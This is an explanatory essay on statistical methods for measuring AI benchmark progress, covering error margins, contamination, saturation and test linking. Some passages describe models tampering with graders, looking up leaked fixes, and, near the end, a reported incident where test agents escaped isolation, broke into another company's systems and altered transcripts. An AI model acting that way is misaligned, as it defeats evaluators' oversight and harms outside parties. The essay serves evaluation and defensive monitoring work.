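For these scores, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.161 + 0.114)/198}$, or 3.7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 7.3 points, so the interval runs from −0.2 to 14.4 points and includes zero.

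But both models answered the same questions, and the question-by-question results contain more information:

| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 150 | 8 | 158 |
| Older model wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 172 | 26 | 198 |

The paired method gives each question a difference of +1 if only the newer model got it right, −1 if only the older one did, and 0 otherwise. With $g$ questions gained and $l$ lost, the average difference is $(g-l)/n$. The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, so

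$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n} - \left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

With 22 questions gained and 8 lost, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.1515 - 0.0050)/198}$, or 2.7 points. The margin is about 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 12.4 points. It excludes zero, although the scores are the same as before.

The paired margin is smaller because the models tend to miss the same questions. If their successes were unrelated, exactly one of two models with these scores would be right on about 55 questions, but this happened on only 30. An exact test uses only those 30. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6% of the time.

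Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no further runs, but it does need the result for each question, which most announcements leave out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Here, the older model's standard error is 2.9 points, close to the 2.7 calculated for the paired difference. A reader can therefore estimate the paired margin from the published score and the number of questions, as long as the two models are fairly close in ability.

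### Repeated runs

A model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely token, did not prevent this. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched one file, inserted the fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder and succeeded. A temperature of zero also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Repeating the runs at the normal temperature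 is the better way to reduce the noise.

With $K$ runs of each task for each model, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the models' average run-to-run variances on a task, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task. Repeating runs reduces only the run-to-run part, but Wang found that this is usually the larger part of the variance in a paired comparison.

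In the example with 198 questions, the total variance of the differences is 0.147. If two thirds of it comes from run-to-run variation, six runs per model reduce the 95% margin from 5.3 points to 3.6. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 3.1.

The evaluator has to average each question's runs before calculating the error. Treating the 6 × 198 answers per model as 1,188 separate questions would give a margin of 2.2 points, which is smaller than the correct margin would be even with unlimited runs of the 198 questions.

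Before starting, the evaluator can estimate the smallest gain that the test is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller's assumptions should give 12.9 and 6.8, because a correlation of 0.5 between the models makes $\omega^2$ equal to 1/12, not 1/9, but repeating helps about as much.

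### Related tasks

The formulas above also assume that the items are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs in one program. If a newer model is better at one item in a group, it is probably better at the others too, so ten related items provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

The remedy is to calculate the error from whole groups. If every group has $m$ tasks and the differences between the models have a correlation of $\rho$ within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of

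$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 198 questions came in 66 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The paired margin would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 5.3 points to 7.5, and the interval would include zero again. For single scores, Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

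### These tasks or tasks like them

An interval can describe the gain on the benchmark's own questions or on similar questions in general. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions "generalized accuracy". For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only run-to-run variation causes error. Generalized accuracy treats the questions as a sample, and another sample might have favoured the newer model less. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes $\omega^2$.

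With the same split of the variance as before, the 95% margins in the example are, in points:

| Runs per model | On these 198 questions | On similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.1 |

After enough runs, even a tiny gain on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would be statistically significant, but it might not carry over to other questions. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

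Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. These numbers apply only to the benchmark's 500 problems, because the calculation includes only run-to-run variation. They are useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether a provider has changed a model, or whether a new scaffold raises the score on that test.

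A claim that AI has become better at a kind of work needs the wider interval, because the claim is about more than those 198 questions. Even that interval assumes the questions are a random sample of that work. Benchmark builders rarely choose questions that way, so the interval can still be too narrow.

With several models, the evaluator can estimate the error in the trend's slope by resampling. They draw a new set of tasks from the benchmark at random, allowing repeats, recalculate every model's score on that set and refit the trend, then repeat the process many times. Each draw has to use the same tasks for all the models, because an unusually easy set would raise all their scores together, and drawing separately for each model would treat that effect as a difference between models.

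## Checking whether the newer model was trained for the test

Even if an evaluator changes nothing between two dates, the same tasks can be easier for later models. Developers train new models on text collected after the benchmark came out, and they know which benchmarks customers look at. A model released before the benchmark had no such help.

### Memory, practice and loopholes

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce a fix it could not have worked out. The points it gains this way don't reflect its ability, because it would lose them on an equivalent task that was not in its training data.

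Training on the test task differs from training on the test's own questions. A developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data without including any from the benchmark. The model then gets better at answering multiple-choice questions, but this narrow improvement does not show that it knows more.

Grader exploitation means passing the grader without doing the task. A model asked to speed up a program could tamper with the timer instead. The gain isn't a real improvement either, even if the trick takes skill. A model can also gain points by accident when tests are too weak to reject a wrong fix. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that in two studies of the original SWE-bench, success rates fell by more than half after researchers filtered out weak tests and leaked solutions.

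Contamination affects a trend most when it grows with the release date. Suppose a model can solve a share $p$ of the tasks by itself and remembers the answers to a share $c$, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. Its score is

$$p + c(1-p)$$

If an older model can solve 40% of a benchmark's questions and a newer one can solve 50%, the true gain is 10 points. If only the newer model has memorized a tenth of the answers, it scores 55% and the measured gain is 15 points. If both have memorized the same tenth, they score 46% and 55%, and the measured gain is 9 points.

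Outsiders can rarely determine $c$. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that nobody else has the training data to check.

### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious faults in the tests or description of 82, which is 59.4% of the audited problems and 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently.

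To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the human fix or the exact task wording for some problems. This shows that the models had seen those problems, but not how much that raised their scores.

Memory helps a model more when the tests are faulty. In one problem, the tests require a parameter named "edit_only" that the description does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software in question. This was one of 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Together they are worth 6.2 points, and the record had risen by about that much in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Earlier models may have solved some of these problems too, so the whole rise did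 not necessarily come from memory.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to remove the advantage of memory. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near each bug. The bugs and the tests stayed the same. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Drop in points |
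|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

The Gemini model ran only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is not comparable with the others. GPT-5.4-mini, the newer of the two OpenAI models, leads GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original problems but trails it by 0.6 on the rewritten ones. Differences this small may be chance, but a trend line through the two models would slope up on the original problems and slightly down on the rewritten ones.

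New names alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while new descriptions lowered them by at most 2 points. The models therefore seem to benefit more from knowing the code than from remembering the bug reports. Some of that benefit reflects a real but narrow ability. A programmer who knows Django well can fix bugs in it faster, but that knowledge doesn't help with a company's private code.

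The rewritten code might also be harder to work with. Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 problems created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This check is too small to settle the question. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer problems with the changes, and the same proportional drop here would be fewer than five problems.

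### Giving every model the same preparation

The best-known work on training for a kind of task is *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025, first posted in 2024). They argue that evaluators cannot detect or prevent such training and should instead give all models the same amount of it before the test.

They tested 56 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from around then began to mention training data that resembled benchmark tasks. To compare models trained with equal computation, they fitted

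$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

Before any adjustment, the newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, mainly because the older models improved so much.

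Fine-tuning could also create the lead artificially. Fine-tuned copies of the older models beat the originals by 8.6 and 22.3 points, and giving both groups the same fine-tuning removed the difference. In another experiment, newer models had no lead on two other question sets when the score depended on which answer the model gave the highest probability. When the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised questions cannot explain that lead, because both formats used the same questions.

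Apparent differences between model families disappeared too. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 models outperformed Llama 2 models trained with the same amount of computation, and Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal fine-tuning, all three families followed much the same curve. The measured gain since November 2023 in performance per unit of computation fell to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

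Those models are now obsolete, and the finding concerns progress among models trained with equal computation. A capability series does not hold training computation fixed, so if newer models are trained with more of it, their scores can still rise after the adjustment.

Later work supports the method for open models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's τ between the benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. But they did not test slopes, and they could use only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples.

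The evaluator's choice of fine-tuning data can affect the result. In Wang and Heckel (2026), *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, one model's accuracy on a maths test varied by over 16% depending on that choice. Their method needs only one question with a known answer. It trains the model on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions, rewarding the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on. Several fine-tuned versions of a Qwen maths model had reported scores averaging 27 points above the original's, and this lead almost vanished once all the models, including the original, had been trained this way. A version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its lead, so the adjustment does not remove every difference.

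The same fine-tuning can also affect two models differently if one of them was trained on the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports experiments on small models that had been trained on a maths test. Fine-tuning on the separate practice problems reduced test error for models that had been trained on the test fewer than ten times, and increased it for those that had been trained on it more often.

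For closed models, an evaluator can at best approximate the method of fine-tuning both models on the same examples before the test. In June 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-4o mini and noted that OpenAI did not specify the training method. An evaluator could send the same examples to two developers only if both offered fine-tuning for the models in question, and even then might not know whether both models got the same training. Putting the same worked examples in every prompt is possible with any model, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it a weaker form of preparation.

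A more practical approach for closed models is to test them on neighbouring tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, did this with seven open models that others had trained on SWE-bench-style repairs. They tested the models on writing, completing and repairing single functions in Django, which supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified's problems. The extra training helped little or not at all on these tasks. The models were small and ran without a scaffold, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that recent general-purpose models have improved at many kinds of coding.

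### Why a stable ranking does not protect the slope

Contamination, like a change of scaffold, can change the slope of a trend without changing the ranking of models. Zhu found an effect of this kind when estimating models' capability for the price index for AI services, using 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks link early models to late ones. Of the nine Zhu could test, six gave models from particular years higher or lower scores than their overall capability would predict. Contamination could cause this, but so could other differences between models of different years.

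Zhu then removed the six benchmarks and estimated everything again. The rank correlation between the old and new capability estimates was 0.998 across 496 models. But the estimated yearly fall in the price of a given level of capability dropped from 59% to 32%, or from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms. With a correction for measurement error, the logarithmic rate fell from 0.75 to 0.35. With the method Zhu had specified in advance, it fell only from 0.51 to 0.34, and the interval for that change includes zero.

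When hundreds of models span a wide range of ability, the distances between them can change while their ranking stays mostly the same. In Zhu's data, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations whether or not the six benchmarks were included. But the distances between individual models changed enough to halve the estimated price of one standard deviation of capability. Zhu's example concerns a trend in prices, but the slope of a capability series depends on the same distances.

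### Checks to run at both dates

The most direct check for contamination is to run both models on public and private items and compare the gains. Suppose the older model scores 42% on the public half and 40% on the private half, and the newer one scores 60% and 52%. The gain is 18 points on public items and 12 on private ones, so up to 6 points of the public gain may come from exposure to the public items. If the public half is easier by the same amount for both models, the difference in difficulty cancels out.

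A 6-point difference is hard to measure because, with 500 tasks in each half and one run per task, its 95% margin of error is also about 6 points. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use with two such halves, reports that models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* treats this pattern as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

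The newer model's gap between public and private scores can mislead on its own, because the two sets of items may differ in difficulty. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 private ones. The public items were probably harder, which could hide several points of contamination. Other benchmarks show no sign of a problem. On *GIM* (2026), for example, a test of reasoning across several fields, ability estimates from public and private items correlated at 0.97 over 47 model configurations. The typical difference between the two estimates was also smaller than their standard error, and this is better evidence for a trend than the correlation is.

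Private test items may not stay private, because testing a closed model means sending them to a company's servers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, keeps 672 items in reserve to replace its 500 test items if they leak. Even if the items stay private, the material they were written from may be public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test written from published case reports, which may have been in a model's training data.

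If no private items exist, the evaluator can write equivalents of the public ones, with new names, numbers or code, and run both models on both versions. A larger drop in the newer model's score suggests that it relied more on familiarity with the public items. Someone has to confirm that the new version is equally hard, as Chen and colleagues tried to do. Entirely new questions avoid the original wording but may test a different mix of skills. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three leading models guessed a hidden wrong answer option much less often for newly generated questions than for older benchmarks, which suggests that they had memorised some of the older ones. New questions can still follow a familiar pattern, so they do not rule out training on the test task.

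Neither model can have memorised items created after the newer model's training ended. If the developer does not publish that date, the release date is a cautious cut-off. Each new model needs a later batch of items, and the first batch may be small. Because batches differ in difficulty, the older model has to run on the same batch as the newer one. The answers may also be online by the time of the test, where an agent with web access can find them.

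Agents can also find answers without the web, because the files supplied with SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks include later versions of each project, which contain the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing these versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7 and GPT-5.4's by 3.3. On 300 tasks in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the same change lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Such a leak can favour the newer model even if both models had access to it, because they differ in how often they search a project's history.

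Blocking the web and deleting later versions prevents most of this, but it can also remove information that a task needs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that some bug reports link to pages or images that an agent without web access cannot open. The restrictions also have to be the same for both models.

Transcripts can show whether an agent looked up an answer or tampered with a grader. If possible, reviewers should not know which model's transcript they are reading. Deciding what counts as cheating requires judgement, because programmers often consult a project's history while debugging, as *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes. Trying to look up a fix does not always help, either. One model in *SWE-Master* (2026) tried to do so on 51 tasks and solved 56.8% of them, close to its overall rate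 of 57.0%. Automatically failing all 51 runs would have understated its ability. Transcripts are a poor way to detect memorised answers, since a remembered fix can look like one the model worked out, especially if the developer hides the model's reasoning.

Very capable agents may get around both kinds of protection. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. The models' safety settings had been deliberately relaxed. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. For such tests, the evaluator also needs to monitor network traffic from outside the environment and keep logs that the agent cannot reach.

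## Continuing the series when the benchmark is full or revised

Even an evaluator who keeps the tasks secret and the setup frozen will eventually have to change the test, because the best models will come to solve nearly every task. Their scores then bunch together just below 100%, however much their abilities differ. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. On a very hard test, a weak model and a far weaker one both score zero. A benchmark can show how far apart two models are only while both score between these extremes.

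### Equal gains in ability, unequal gains in score

Near either end of the scale, a model has to improve a lot to gain a few points. Converting percentages to log odds partly corrects for this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are their natural logarithm:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rise from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the log odds. A rise from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 19, which adds 0.75. The second gain is half as large in percentage points but almost twice as large in log odds. It also halves the number of failures, while the first gain reduces them by a fifth.

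Suppose the log odds of the best model rise by exactly 1 every year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score (%) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
| Gain in points | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

Someone who saw only the first four scores would think progress was speeding up, and someone who saw only the last four would think it was coming to an end.

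Converting scores to log odds can't restore the precision that a test loses near its ceiling. With $n$ tasks and a score of $p$, the standard error of the log odds is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 500 tasks, that is 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 98%.

Faulty tasks make matters worse, because they put the ceiling below 100%. If 3% of the tasks are impossible, a model that scores 95% has odds of 95 to 2 on the sound tasks. If 4% are impossible, its odds are 95 to 1. An error of one percentage point in the estimated ceiling therefore changes the log odds by 0.69, nearly as much as a gain from 90% to 95%. Guessing also raises the floor, to 25% on a test with four options per question.

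Time horizon estimates also become imprecise near a benchmark's ceiling. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra nearly saturated the task suite, so the estimate of its 50% horizon runs from 8 minutes to 1 hour, a range of almost three doublings.

### When a benchmark counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models can't be reliably separated but their scores are lower than that, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still raise the scores. Matching human performance does not by itself count as saturation, since models can still differ above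 that level.

They measure saturation by comparing the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

Here SE is the standard error of the difference. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and more often in older ones. Expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but this result is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

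The count of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks in place of the number itself, so that the largest benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 400 tasks therefore counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 88%, the standard error is then 9.5 points and the index is 0.84, which they class as high saturation. With all 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.1 points and the index is 0.03, which they class as low. When they used the full number of tasks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed.

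The formula also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would get a high index. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular benchmark still separates two models will learn more from a paired comparison of their results on each task.

### Joining an old test to a new one

When scores begin to bunch near the maximum, the evaluator needs a harder test and a way to put both tests on one scale. Linking provides the common scale, using either tasks that appear in both tests or models evaluated on both.

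The mathematics follows from one assumption: if a model has twice another model's odds of success on one task, it has twice the other's odds on every task. The odds must then be a number that depends only on the model, divided by a number that depends only on the task. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

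Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $d$ is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The formula is the Rasch model, the simplest form of item-response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their log odds. Ability likewise cancels out when one model attempts two tasks, leaving the difference in difficulty. A model's results on both tests therefore show how much harder one is than the other.

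In this invented example, all tasks within a test are equally difficult. Model A is no longer available, and nobody ran model D on the old test.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | |
| Model B | 70% | 25% |
| Model C | 86% | 44% |
| Model D | | 65% |

The old test's difficulty is defined as zero. Model B has log odds of 0.85 on the old test and −1.10 on the new one, so the new test is harder by 1.95. Model C has 1.82 and −0.24, a difference of 2.06. The average puts the new test's difficulty at 2.00. Model D's log odds on the new test are 0.62, which puts its ability at 2.62. Model A's ability is −0.85, so the gain from A to D is 3.47. D would have scored about 93% on the old test, above C's 86%, although its published score on the new test is 65%.

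If each test has 200 tasks, the step of 2.00 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.33. Running more models on both tests would narrow it. These models should come from several developers and score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests, so the evaluator has to start running both before the old test is full. If the step is 1.2 for one model and 2.8 for another, and chance cannot explain the difference, the two tests probably measure different skills and no single number can link their scores.

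Shared tasks let an evaluator compare a newer model with an older one that its developer has already withdrawn. The evaluator keeps a block of the old tasks in the new test and compares the older model's saved results on that block with the newer model's. If the older model solved 20% of the block and the newer one solves 80%, the gain is 2.77 in log odds.

This calculation assumes that the shared tasks are as hard now as they were then. If their solutions have leaked into training data and the newer model scores 90% instead of 80%, the measured gain rises to 3.58. To detect this, the evaluator can estimate each shared task's difficulty separately from the old and the new results, and drop any task whose difficulty has changed relative to the rest of the block. But if all the shared tasks have become easier by the same amount, the results look exactly as they would if the newer models had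 improved.

METR (2026) carried over old scores unchanged for three early models, which requires the stronger assumption that both suites already have the same scale.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of American students to track performance over time. According to Education Week (1990), officials saw large declines in reading between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds, and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. They doubted that students had become so much worse in two years, so they delayed the 1986 results and then published them without a comparison to earlier years.

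Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, looked for the cause and ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes to the assessment itself, and they concluded that existing data could not show how large the effect of those changes was. An evaluator who changes both the setup and the model likewise cannot tell how much of the difference between the two scores comes from each.

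Only new data could show whether the 1986 results were genuine, so officials tested more students in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis. Zwick (1992) later attributed part of the apparent drop to changes in the order and context of the questions. A question can therefore become harder because of where it appears in a test, even if its wording stays the same.

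The episode made officials much more cautious about small changes. Education Week (1988) reported that the Education Department would pay for a series of studies to validate how it administered the test.

A task's context on an AI benchmark includes the instructions, tools, time limit and anything else in the model's context window. If any of these changes, a shared task may become easier or harder, even if its text is identical. AI evaluators have an advantage over school testers because they can give both versions of a test to the same unchanged model, provided its weights were saved. The students of 1984 were two years older by 1986.

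### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. They give each model a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A steep slope means that scores rise quickly once models become capable enough for the benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the known scores. The fit did not use release dates, yet the capabilities of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between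 GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results come in, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

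Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope means by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index value of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

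According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months and on WeirdML in two and a half years. ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better until it is full, but WeirdML can support a longer series.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the index's current statistical method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI notes that because it estimates everything together, new data can shift the values of older models even if their own scores have not changed. A trend plot should therefore take all its values from the same edition of the index.

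The data are the main weakness for measuring a trend. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with consistent setups but took other scores from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. The formula has no term for the setup, so any gain from a better scaffold counts as capability.

The size of this error depends on the slope of the benchmark. A scaffold effect of 11 points, the largest that Epoch AI found for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, would add 0.45 to the log odds if it raised a score from 50% to 61%. That adds about 2 index points, or two months of progress at the recent rate, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and almost 6 points, or nearly five months, on one with a slope of 0.08. A model's scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect of an error on one. But if newer models had better scaffolds on most of the benchmarks, the errors would not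 average out, and the trend would be too steep.

A single capability score also doesn't show a model's specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If an evaluator used only Claude models to link an image test to a coding test, the coding test would seem easier than it is.

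When hardly any model scores well on a new benchmark, most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve relating capability to score. Ho and colleagues think this makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. A model that later does well on one of them could then get too high a capability estimate until more results come in.

Linking can carry a series past a full benchmark, estimate scores that nobody measured and correct for one version being harder than another. It can also correct for a new setup, if several models ran the old test in the old setup and the new test in the new one. The estimated step includes the effects of both changes. But this works only if the new setup helps every model equally. If it helps newer models more, the measured trend will include that extra help. Linking cannot connect two tests if every model is at the ceiling of one or the floor of the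 other. It also cannot separate ability from practice if developers have trained their newer models for all the tests.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon is also an item-response scale. In its formula, the log odds of success are $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$, where the model's horizon $h$ represents its ability and the human time $t$ the task's difficulty. METR can place a new task on the scale using only its human time, so it can extend its suite without shared tasks. The method assumes, however, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

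Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall, and used the same curve for every model. Apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the curve was close to straight. It was also better than a straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, by all twelve measures they used. For most individual models the improvement was within the margin of error, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models.

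Suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes (the flat stretch) and 1 unit above 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings and requires 0.66 units of extra ability. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours also takes 3.3 doublings but requires 3.3 units. METR's chart shows both steps at the same height, although the second requires five times as much extra ability.

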